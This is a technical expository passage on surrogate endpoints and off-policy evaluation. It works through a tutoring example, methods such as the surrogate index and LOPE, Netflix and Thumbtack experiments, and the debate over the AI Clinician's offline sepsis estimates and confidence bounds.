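Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A cancer trial that counts deaths takes years, but doctors can measure a tumour within months, so some trials use tumour size as a *surrogate endpoint*. The statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for this practice in 1989. As *PROXIMA* (2026) summarises them, they set out when a treatment's effect on the surrogate can substitute for its effect on the true endpoint. The central requirement is surrogacy. If $x$ is the context, $a$ the action, $s$ the early signal and $r$ the late outcome, surrogacy means that

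$$P(r \mid x, a, s) = P(r \mid x, s)$$

In a causal diagram, where an arrow means that one thing affects another, the tutoring example looks like this:

```
help ─────────► quiz ─────────► exam
  │                               ▲
  └ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ┘
     surrogacy rules this arrow out
```

The context may affect all three. Without the dashed arrow, any effect of the help on the exam has to pass through the quiz.

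Surrogacy can fail even when the kind of help has no direct effect on the exam. Suppose ability affects both the quiz and the exam but isn't in the records. A student who fails the quiz after reading a full solution is probably weaker than one who fails it after a hint. Knowing the kind of help as well as the quiz result then improves the forecast of the exam, which violates surrogacy.

The school has past exam results for both hints and solutions, so it can check whether the quiz is a valid surrogate for the exam. The first section showed that it isn't. If the tutor started showing videos, the school couldn't do this check for them because it would have no exam results from students who had watched them.

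### The surrogate index

One signal seldom carries the whole effect of a treatment. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several into a single forecast. The method has two steps:

1. Using old records that contain both early signals and late outcomes, fit a model $\hat q(x,s)$ that predicts the outcome.
2. Run the new policy for a short time on $m$ people, apply the model to their early signals, and average the predictions:

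$$\hat V_{\text{index}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat q(x_j, s_j)$$

The old records can omit the actions, but the signals must jointly satisfy surrogacy and must predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. The second assumption, called comparability, can fail for ordinary reasons. Saito and colleagues give the example of listeners who prefer different songs in different seasons.

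Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomised experiment in California, which the World Bank describes as a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients. They used employment rates in the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The index would have given the estimate after a year and a half, with a standard error 35% smaller than measuring employment directly over the nine years. A study that measured employment directly would need about 2.4 times as many participants to be that precise.

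The index is more precise because it leaves out everything that happens to people after the sixth quarter, such as illnesses and factory closures. For the same reason, it would have missed any effect of the programme on employment in year five that didn't show up in the first six quarters, and the standard error would have been just as small.

The test conditions also favoured the method. Early employment is part of the outcome, and a job-assistance programme gives most of its help before anyone measures the signals. The researchers could check that six quarters were enough because they already had the nine-year results, but someone evaluating a new programme would have to guess how many quarters they needed.

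### How the index goes wrong for the tutor

Suppose the school tries its new policy for a week and 74% of students pass the quiz. It then applies the exam pass rates from its old records:

| | Share of students | Exam pass rate, old records | Exam pass rate, new policy | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz | 74% | 71.4% | 54.1% | 12.9 points |
| Failed the quiz | 26% | 38.2% | 27.7% | 2.7 points |
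| All | 100% | 62.8% | 47.2% | 15.6 points |

The index predicts that 62.8% of students will pass the exam, the same wrong estimate that fitted Q evaluation gave when it had no record of the help. The school would expect the pass rate to rise by 6 points, but it would fall by 9.6.

The error is in the first step, when the school works out how well a quiz pass predicts an exam pass. The quiz results in the second step are correct. In the old records, 71% of the students who passed the quiz had received a hint. Under the new policy, only 14% have. The others passed after reading a full solution, and passing that way is a much weaker sign that a student will pass the exam.

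The school could include the kind of help as an input to the model. The forecast would then be correct, but it would no longer depend on surrogacy, and it would work only for kinds of help that already have exam results. The school could also look for a better signal, perhaps a second quiz a few weeks later, after students have forgotten a method they only copied.

#### The surrogate paradox

An action can improve the early signal and still make the outcome worse, even when people with better signals have better outcomes. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) warn in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that relying on a single surrogate can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

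In the tutoring example, the cause is a second effect that the signal doesn't capture. Full solutions help students pass the quiz but teach them less. Similarly, an aggressive cancer treatment can shrink the tumour but damage the patient's health. Saito and colleagues mention clickbait, which attracts clicks now but drives users away later.

The paradox can also arise when the signal and the outcome share a cause. Strong students do well on both the quiz and the exam. If the tutor leaked the quiz questions, quiz marks would rise without anyone becoming stronger, and if students also learned even slightly less, their exam results would fall.

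Averaging alone can create the paradox. Suppose that with hints, every student gets 55 marks on the quiz, and 60% of students with that mark pass the exam. With solutions, half of the students get 40 marks and half get 80, and their exam pass rates are 20% and 70%. Solutions raise the average mark from 55 to 60 but lower the exam pass rate from 60% to 45%. This version of the paradox is the easiest to fix because, if surrogacy holds, an index that uses each student's mark and the correct curve relating marks to exam results gives the right answer.

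### Splitting the outcome in two

Off-policy evaluation with old exam results doesn't need surrogacy, but it has large weights and ignores the quiz. Saito and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called long-term off-policy evaluation, or LOPE. They split the expected outcome into two parts:

$$q(x,a,s) = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s)$$

The first part, $g$, depends only on the early signals. The second, $h$, is the part that still depends on the action once the signals are known. Surrogacy is the special case where $h$ is zero. For the tutor, suppose we set $g$ to 0.8 after a quiz pass and 0.4 after a fail. Then $h$ is zero for a hint, and for a solution it is −0.3 after a pass and −0.2 after a fail.

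The estimator weights the first part and models the second:

$$\hat V_{\text{LOPE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ w(x_i,s_i)\big(r_i - \hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big) + \hat h(x_i,\pi)\Big], \qquad w(x,s) = \frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(s \mid x)$ is the probability of seeing signal $s$ under the new policy, and $\hat h(x,\pi)$ is the average of $\hat h$ over the actions the new policy would take and the signals they would produce. For each old record, the estimator subtracts the estimated action part, $\hat h$, from the result. It multiplies the remainder by the ratio of the signal's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, then adds $\hat h(x,\pi)$.

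The weights come from the old records. By Bayes' rule,

$$w(x,s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x,s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

An ordinary classifier can estimate $\pi_0(a \mid x,s)$, the chance that a person with context $x$ and signal $s$ received action $a$. A short trial of the new policy can make these estimates more accurate, but the method works without one. For the tutor, the weights are the visit ratios from the last section, 1.32 for a quiz pass and 0.59 for a fail.

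In the example, removing the action part leaves an average of 0.8 for students who passed the quiz and 0.4 for those who failed, regardless of the help they received. Reweighting gives 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.696. Under the new policy, 64% of students would receive a solution and pass the quiz, and 16% would receive one and fail, so the action part averages 0.64 × (−0.3) + 0.16 × (−0.2) = −0.224. Adding the two parts gives 0.472, the correct pass rate.

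#### Smaller weights, and what they cost

Each signal weight is an average of the action weights that could have led to that signal, and averaging removes variation. Saito and colleagues show exactly how much:

$$\mathrm{Var}[w(x,a)] - \mathrm{Var}[w(x,s)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0(a \mid x,s)}[w(x,a)]\big]$$

The right-hand side can't be negative. In the tutoring example, the mean squared weight falls from 3.25 to 1.13, so a noisy exam result affects the estimate much less.

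In exchange, LOPE depends more on $\hat h$ than the doubly robust estimator does on its outcome model. Even when the logging probabilities are correct, LOPE corrects only errors in $\hat h$ that are the same for every action, given the context and signal. Predictions that are 10 points too high for all students who passed the quiz don't bias the estimate, but predictions that are 10 points too high for solutions and correct for hints raise the tutor's estimate by 5.6 points.

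With $\hat h$ set to zero, LOPE gives the same estimate as the surrogate index, 62.8%. If $\hat h$ captures only half of the true difference between hints and solutions, the estimate is 55.0%. The school would then correctly prefer the old policy, but it would underestimate the loss from switching as 1.8 points instead of 9.6.

Saito and colleagues state that LOPE is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or the model correctly estimates the differences between actions. For the surrogacy condition, their proof also assumes that the model's error doesn't depend on the action, which surrogacy alone can't guarantee. If the help had no direct effect on the exam but the fitted model wrongly included one, the estimate would still be biased.

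LOPE's advantage also depends on how the outcome model is learned. In the example, with 1,000 records and a perfect outcome model known in advance, LOPE's standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the doubly robust estimator. If the school instead uses those 1,000 records to estimate a separate exam pass rate for each combination of help and quiz result, the weighted corrections cancel within each group, LOPE becomes the direct method, and its standard error rises to 2.8 points. LOPE has an advantage only if the model can learn the action part from less data than these separate estimates need, for example because an action has a similar effect on many kinds of user.

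#### Tests of LOPE

The first tests simulated 1,000 users and 30 actions, so Saito and colleagues knew the true values and could set how much of the outcome the early signals explained. With 200 records, LOPE's mean squared error was 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's. With 1,000 records, it was 71% lower than that of the surrogate index, whose bias doesn't shrink with more data. Even when surrogacy held exactly, LOPE's error was 10% lower than the index's.

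LOPE's advantage over the index was smaller when the outcome was very noisy. At the highest noise level, LOPE's error was 45% lower than the doubly robust estimator's but only 5% lower than the index's, a difference that was not statistically significant. LOPE picked the better of two policies about 85% of the time at that level, compared with 79% for the doubly robust estimator. The simulation's action part was also easier to model than the tutor's, because it did not depend on the early signals.

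The team then tested the methods on a three-week experiment from May 2023 on a large music-streaming service. About four million users each received recommendations from one of three policies, which chose among more than 1,000 playlists, albums and podcasts. The early signals were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes on day 7, and the late outcome was streams on day 21. The team applied the methods to older records and the early signals, then compared the estimates with the results of the full experiment.

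| Mean squared error (thousandths) | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOPE | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Doubly robust | 8.1 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Surrogate index | 8.3 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| IPS | 8.5 | 9.7 | 6.6 |

LOPE was the most accurate for all three policies, and the doubly robust estimator's errors were 9 to 15% larger. LOPE's lead was much smaller than in most of the simulations. Two weeks is also a short gap between signal and outcome, and Saito and colleagues recommend testing the method on longer gaps.

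### When the new policy keeps acting

Unlike a training course, a recommendation system or a daily medicine continues after the early signals are measured. Tran and colleagues show that, for such treatments, the surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the signals are measured. In the ten-week version of the tutoring example, the new policy gives hints 60 percentage points less often each week, and each hint is worth 1.6 points. The full loss is 9.6 points, but even a perfect index that used only the first week's quiz would give a loss of about 1 point, which is the loss if the old policy returned in week two.

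Tran and colleagues therefore use the short experiment to learn how the treatment changes people's states and the reward in each state. They then project both forward as though the treatment continued. In a simulated video service, where the state was how long a customer had subscribed and the reward was revenue, two periods of data were enough to match the true effect of treatments of any length. An index based on the same two periods gave the same low estimate however long the treatment lasted. But when the simulation hid a state that strongly affected later revenue, the new method was severely biased. It also works only if rewards arrive during the experiment, so it would suit subscription payments better than an exam in March.

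#### Ten per cent of the way through

A different approach is to assume that the future looks the same under both policies once the first few steps are known. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, call this soft surrogacy. If $\tau_\ell$ is everything observed in the first $\ell$ steps, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t > \ell} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_\ell\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{t > \ell} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_\ell\Big]$$

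Suppose an old drug works for half of patients and a new one for 70%, and anyone who has improved by day five keeps improving as long as treatment continues. The new drug changes how many patients have improved by day five, but not what happens to them afterward. Ordinary surrogacy is stricter, because it requires patients to have the same future even if they stop treatment. Neither condition holds for the tutor, because students under the new policy keep getting more solutions.

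The simplest version of the method uses old records to train a model that predicts the full return from the first steps, then averages the model's predictions over short runs of the new policy. Another version gives more weight to old records that resemble these short runs, and a third adds a doubly robust correction.

Nam and colleagues tested these methods on two medical simulators. In the sepsis simulator, the old policy could give antibiotics or ventilation, and the new one could also give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and they had 5,000 complete episodes from the old policy and 500 short ones from the new. After two steps, their estimates had an error of 0.03 to 0.04. That is small compared with the true difference between the policies, which was 0.17, and only 0.01 to 0.02 more than the error from following 500 patients to the end.

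The HIV results are weaker than they first appear. Episodes had 200 steps, and the new policy was worth 405 compared with 337 for the old one. After 20 steps, the errors ranged from 51 to 67, about as large as the difference between the policies. The paper labels these figures as mean squared errors, but they look like ordinary errors, because the methods that failed completely had errors of about 400, nearly the policy's whole value. With two of the new estimators, the difference between the policies was highly significant, but the significance test treated predictions as observed returns and so ignored bias. After 50 steps, the most accurate method was to assume that the last reward would continue, since most patients were stable by then.

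#### Actions with no history

In both simulators, the new policy used treatments or doses that the old records didn't contain, so importance weights can't be used. The method can still work because it predicts returns from patients' states and ignores the actions. It assumes that a patient's state determines the reward, and that the old records include patients who reached similar states by other means.

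Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, applied this idea to records from many earlier policies. They tested their method, SLEV, in simulators of HIV treatment and kidney dialysis. For HIV, they trained it on 70 policies that always gave at least one drug, then predicted the results of 40 policies that could also give none. For dialysis, they trained it on 200 policies with a fixed menu of doses and tested it on 40 that could choose any dose. In both simulators, SLEV was more accurate than the alternatives when given only a small part of the episode. It was also more accurate than the other methods at flagging dangerous HIV policies early, with the value of the worst tenth of the old policies as the threshold.

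A test on real batteries showed how the method can fail. The task was to predict from the first five charging cycles whether a battery would last more than 550 cycles. SLEV classified 86.7% of 83 batteries correctly after training on 41 others. When it was trained on only the 24 of those 41 that had lasted fewer than 700 cycles, its accuracy fell to 26.5%, far worse than chance. The early signals were as good as before, but the training data no longer included any batteries that lasted 700 cycles or more.

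A second method, SLED, learns one general discharge curve from the old batteries and adjusts it slightly using each new battery's first cycles. It scored 74.6% with either training set. That stability is useful, but the score may be less impressive than it looks. If the badly trained SLEV labelled every battery short-lived, then 73.5% of the test batteries were long-lived, and labelling them all long-lived would have done almost as well as SLED.

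### Learning from a rare outcome and frequent signals

A shop that wants to train a policy, rather than value one, often has a few purchases and a great many clicks. Takehi and colleagues use both in a method called HyPeR. Written as an estimate of a policy's value, its main part is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(\hat q(x_i,a_i,s_i) - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big) + \frac{o_i}{p(o_i \mid x_i)}\,w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big)\Big]$$

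The first term predicts the purchase from the context and action. The second improves that prediction with the clicks, which are available for every record. The third uses the purchase where it is visible ($o_i = 1$) and divides by the chance of seeing it to make up for the records where it isn't. The estimate therefore doesn't need surrogacy. Clicks only reduce the noise, which they do whenever they help predict purchases. During training, the method applies the same corrections to the policy gradient.

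HyPeR can also reward clicks directly, with a weight $\gamma$, even if the shop cares only about purchases. This adds bias but reduces noise further. Takehi and colleagues tested this in simulations with 2,000 records, in which the learner normally saw a fifth of the target rewards. When visible target rewards were especially scarce, optimizing the mixture of rewards could beat optimizing the target alone, even when both versions were scored only on the target. They choose $\gamma$ by training policies with different weights and comparing them on held-out records.

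That comparison matters a great deal if the signals are misleading. For the tutor, any $\gamma$ above 0.35 on quiz passes would make full solutions score higher than hints. If there are very few exam results, the held-back records might not reveal the mistake.

Takehi and colleagues also tested HyPeR on KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video platform in which 1,411 users had watched all 3,317 videos. The target was the share of each video that a user watched, and the researchers hid 80% of these values. The four frequent signals were a bonus for watching at least twice the video's length, a penalty for watching less than half, a measure that favoured new videos, and another that favoured long ones. HyPeR beat the methods that used only one kind of reward. But the bonus and the penalty were calculated from the watch time the researchers had hidden, so the signals were more informative about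 the target than clicks usually are about purchases.

### What streaming services use

The simplest early signal is an *auto-surrogate*, which is the outcome itself measured over a shorter period. A service that cares about viewing over two months can look at viewing over two weeks. Spotify similarly forecasts podcast listening from the first few days.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 200 finished Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms (versions of the service shown to separate groups of users). Conclusions from an index built on 14 days of data agreed with the effects measured on day 63 about 95% of the time.

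That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes to a mature service probably make no detectable difference, and agreeing about those is easy. The index found 65% of the changes that significantly raised the outcome by day 63. According to *PROXIMA*, 79% of the changes that the index would have launched also passed the day-63 test. These figures suggest that no more than about a tenth of all the changes passed that test, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the day-63 launch decisions around 90% of the time. The index is still useful because it finds most of the improvements seven weeks sooner, but Netflix would miss about a third of them by relying on it.

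The day-63 result is itself a stand-in for a later outcome. People may watch a service heavily for two months without being satisfied with it, and comparing day 14 with day 63 would not reveal that.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from companies that run such experiments, suggests that Netflix's high agreement leaves limited room for a more elaborate index to improve on it. Its participants also described cases where an auto-surrogate may do badly. A company that wants more monthly active users has no obvious equivalent to measure in a two-week experiment. Travel bookings are too rare to count over a few days, so a travel site needs other signs that someone intends to book. Short-term revenue can mislead when a platform can raise it in ways that reduce engagement, such as showing more ads. Using an auto-surrogate is also risky for new products and radical redesigns,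 because users may respond to them in unfamiliar ways.

#### Weighting signals by past experiments

A surrogate index usually learns from differences between people, such as students who pass the quiz doing better in the exam. A company with many finished experiments can learn from differences between policies instead. Suppose the school had run several experiments that changed only the share of hints. The exam pass rate would have fallen by 5.3 points for every 10-point rise in the quiz pass rate. The new policy raised quiz passes by 18 points, so this pattern predicts a 9.6-point fall in exam passes, which matches the actual fall.

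Netflix built a measure of this kind by combining several short-term metrics, with weights based on their effects in earlier experiments. Fitting the weights takes some care when the experiments are small, because the same users supply both the early and the late measurements, and chance differences between groups can recreate the misleading correlation between people. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix decided whether to adopt the new measure. The company used 123 past tests to estimate how much its main long-term metric would have gained if it had launched changes according to each candidate rule. The new measure did better than the existing one, so Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

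The 123 tests were all similar to the ones the measure was meant for, mainly tests of changes to recommendations and other features inside the product. This matters because the relationship between signal and outcome depends on the kind of change being tested. Suppose the school kept its old policy but wrote better hints, which raised the quiz pass rate after a hint from 50% to 60% and left the exam pass rate for each quiz result unchanged. The overall quiz pass rate would rise by 8 points and the exam pass rate by 3.2 points. The pattern from the earlier experiments would predict a 4.3-point fall in the exam pass rate, while the ordinary surrogate index, which was so wrong about the new policy, would predict a 2.7-point rise.

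## How far can an offline estimate be trusted before deployment?

A streaming service can try a new policy on some of its users and withdraw it if the results are poor. Hospitals have much less freedom to experiment, so researchers who train treatment policies usually evaluate them on old patient records first. The best-known example involves treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

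### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They described each patient by 48 measurements and grouped similar cases into 750 clusters, which served as the states.

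Each patient's record ended with a single reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The team counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination of doses, then used these counts to compute the policy with the highest expected return. They left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so that the policy couldn't recommend treatments doctors had hardly ever tried.

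They estimated the policy's value using self-normalised importance weights. If a policy recommends a single dose in each situation, any patient whose doctors ever chose a different dose gets zero weight, so for the evaluation they assumed that the policy followed its own recommendation only 99% of the time. They built 500 versions from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on estimated value. They then tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, using deaths in hospital as the outcome because those records didn't include 90-day survival.

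The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to the doses it recommended. The trade magazine The Engineer reported that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

The figure of 84.5 is too good to be believable. A patient who survives after the full 18 steps has a discounted return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, so the estimate is close to what the formula gives when nobody dies. Stays were often shorter, which raises the maximum because the final reward is discounted less. At the average length in the Boston records, about 14 steps, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of 1 to 2%. By the same conversion, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to about 17%, close to the actual rate of 16.4% in the test hospitals. To reach 84.5, the AI Clinician would have had to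 prevent about nine in ten deaths in a disease for which, as the team noted, a decade or more of attempts at new treatments had failed.

### Which patients the estimate counts

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how this can happen. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's creators, trained a similar policy on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the recommended treatment throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout.

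Patients whose treatment matches a policy from start to finish are also unusual. Estimating the value of never giving either treatment means relying on patients who received neither, and most of them were less ill to begin with. Under one self-normalised estimator, this policy had a higher estimated value than both the doctors' policy and the learned policy.

The AI Clinician's 1% allowance for other doses does little to fix this. If we spread that 1% evenly over the other 24 combinations, one dose that differs from the recommended one cuts a patient's weight in the estimate by a factor of about 2,400, assuming the doctors were equally likely to choose either dose.

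In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same oddity in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the estimate leaves out the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have chosen different doses.

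Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate rests on the healthiest patients, so it is not comparable with the other two. They denied that their own policy benefited from the same bias, because it gives vasopressors more often than the doctors did. In more than two thirds of the states, doctors had chosen, over 5% of the time, the treatment it recommended.

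The reply explains the no-drug result but concedes that the method can rank a dangerous policy above real treatment. Agreement between doctors and the policy in single states is also weak evidence that they agree over whole stays. If doctors had a 60% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, independent of the other steps, they would agree at 14 steps in a row for about 0.08% of patients, or roughly 60 of the 79,073.

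Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate patients receiving the doctors' treatment, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This close match doesn't show that the model can predict what would happen if patients received the AI Clinician's recommended treatment. The team agreed with its critics that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use on patients.

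### Sicker patients, different clusters and late measurements

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so any severity that the 750 states don't capture confounds the estimate and makes treatment look more harmful than it is. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost none of these patients had gone untreated in the records, so the algorithm had few bad outcomes to count against minimal treatment and many to count against the alternatives.

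Low mortality among patients who received the doses a policy recommends is weak evidence that the policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, and found that it was lowest where the gap was smallest. They got a similar curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose, and patients who receive large doses are very ill.

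The results also depend on how the analyst defines the states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatment choices, and agreement fell to 14% with 200 clusters. The AI Clinician paper reports a similar test with 500 different estimates of the doctors' policy. The system's lower bound stayed above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of cases.

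Four-hour steps cause a different kind of error. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor, all within one step. The averaged record may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, which suggests that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found a related mistake in most of the past decade's reinforcement-learning papers on sepsis, including their own. The way these papers lined up measurements and treatments sometimes let a policy use later events to explain earlier ones. If the test records have the same fault, the policy still scores well. In simulations, policies trained this way gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and saved no lives, while corrected ones reduced mortality by 8 to 10%.

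### What has happened at the bedside

The first study of the AI Clinician in British hospitals ran the system in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty, according to the study's protocol, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022). In the next study, described in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the system runs on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, this second stage is meant to check that the tool is acceptable to clinicians and technically feasible, in preparation for later trials. Neither study was designed to show whether more patients survive. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

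The closest thing to a test of such advice on doctors used written cases and a different model. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first estimated its model's value from the records of 6,928 patients, using the same kind of weights as were used for the AI Clinician. Overall, the model's estimated value was significantly higher than the doctors'. Among patients with a wide range of reasonable treatments, this advantage disappeared and may have reversed, but the estimate was too noisy to tell.

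They then gave complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians without advice chose a treatment the panel considered optimal 47.1% of the time. Those who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%, but many changed a poor recommendation into a similar but better plan. An offline estimate of the model's value assumes that doctors follow its advice exactly, so it could be wrong about the effect of deploying the model even if it were right about the value of following the advice.

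### Five checks for a push notification

Lee and colleagues studied a case that is statistically much easier. A marketplace sends each user one of about five push notifications, and it chose among them almost uniformly at random when it collected the records. Each message involves only one decision, so there are no importance weights to multiply across steps, and the random choice rules out hidden factors that affect both which notification is sent and whether the user buys. But a sale can take up to 30 days to register, so the system learned from a same-day signal instead.

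Before anyone looks at an estimated improvement, Lee and colleagues recommend five checks, in this order:

1. Alignment: do the messages that earn the most proxy reward also lead to the most sales?
2. Tool fit: does choosing a message for each user beat sending everyone the same good one?
3. Learnability: does the reward appear often enough for the system to learn from it?
4. Estimation: are the confidence intervals correct, and do enough records match the new policy?
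5. Delay: how long will it take before anyone can know the result?

The first check was tested on an artificial problem with a known answer. Five options had true success rates from 10% to 30%. The proxy reward was the true outcome plus noise and a bonus, and the worst option got the largest bonus. Across users, the proxy had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome, because people who succeeded scored higher than people who got the same option and failed. Across options, the correlation was −1.0, because the bonuses exactly reversed the ranking. A system that maximises this proxy gives everyone the worst option and succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random.

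The check is less reliable when the ranking is only partly wrong. Lee and colleagues used a public dataset in which a program identifies the type of forest at a location, with the program's confidence as the proxy. They then gradually increased the weight given to rare types, a common adjustment. At a middle setting, following the proxy was already 27% worse than always naming the most common type, but the correlation across types was still +0.21. A rule that stops only when the correlation is negative would have accepted this reward.

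The second and third checks catch mistakes that a single estimate can miss. In a simulation where users' characteristics made no difference, a personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, just by avoiding the bad options. In another, two rewards had the same best policy, but the system saw one every time and the other only 10% of the time. A static estimate scored them equally. When the researchers replayed the records step by step, as if the system were learning live, the frequent reward was ahead by as much as 50 percentage points before the two converged.

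#### The interval trap

The fourth check concerns what Lee and colleagues call the interval trap. With five messages, a policy that always picks one message per user matches only about a fifth of the records, so its estimated value is noisy. Analysts often measure the noise by *bootstrapping*, which means resampling the records with replacement and recalculating the estimate hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval.

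An interval based on the standard error of the average bootstrap result is far too narrow. For the tutor's one-week estimate, the bootstrap results would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which gives an interval of about 7 points either side. The average of 500 results has a standard error of only 0.16 points, which would give an interval of 0.3 points either side. Drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow this second interval further without adding any information about students.

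A correctly calculated interval can also be narrow and miss the true value if the estimator is biased. On real click records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop, the direct method gave an interval of 0.438% to 0.474% for a policy whose measured click rate was 0.420%. The intervals from weighting methods were about twenty times as wide but included the measured rate.

#### What happened at the marketplace

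At the marketplace, the same-day signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with sales across the five messages, so the system was learning to choose messages that sold less. Lee and colleagues recommend removing that reward, but the evidence is thin. With so few messages, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this negative about one time in fifteen, and the analysis used a single split of the data into earlier and later periods. With correct intervals, there is no clear evidence that any of the candidate rewards beats the existing policy.

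Thumbtack, an online marketplace, later ran a live test with a reward that had passed the checks and found no overall increase in business. In one group of users, the policy beat random assignment by 43%, though this finding was exploratory. Lee and colleagues attribute the overall result to the messages being too similar for any policy to exploit their differences, which is plausible. However, the company didn't randomly assign users to the old or new reward, so nobody knows whether the checks picked a better one. All four authors work at Thumbtack, and they published only relative figures because the data are confidential, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

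### What a confidence bound covers

A 95% lower bound is a number calculated so that, in at least 95% of possible samples, it lies below the policy's true value. One of the simplest bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted reward lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_{\text{IPS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the tutor's single decision, the largest weight is $b = 4$. With 1,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 15.5 percentage points, and the school could be 95% confident that the new policy's pass rate is at least 31.7%. With ten weekly decisions, the largest weight is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the margin grows to about 4 million percentage points. The bound is still valid, but the school can no longer learn anything about the pass rate from it.

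Bootstrap bounds are usually tighter, and Komorowski and colleagues used them for the AI Clinician. But they can be badly wrong if the data lack the important cases, as the school's ten-week records usually do. Resampling can't add the missing students, so the interval may be narrow and far too low. The AI Clinician's interval was probably too high instead. The middle half of its bootstrap estimates lay between 84.3 and 87.7, as one would expect if a few surviving patients had nearly all the weight. The team acknowledged that its intervals might be biased.

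Choosing the policy with the highest bound, like choosing the one with the highest estimate, favours policies that look good by chance. To make the bounds for 500 policies all hold at once with 95% confidence, a school could set $\delta$ to 0.05/500, which would widen the tutor's margin from 15.5 to 27.1 points. The AI Clinician's developers addressed the problem without widening the margin this way, by testing their chosen version on data from different hospitals.

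An interval may also leave out uncertainty in the models behind the estimate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) resampled patients 500 times but kept all the fitted models fixed. Its intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of test patients, but not from the choice of patients used to fit the models.

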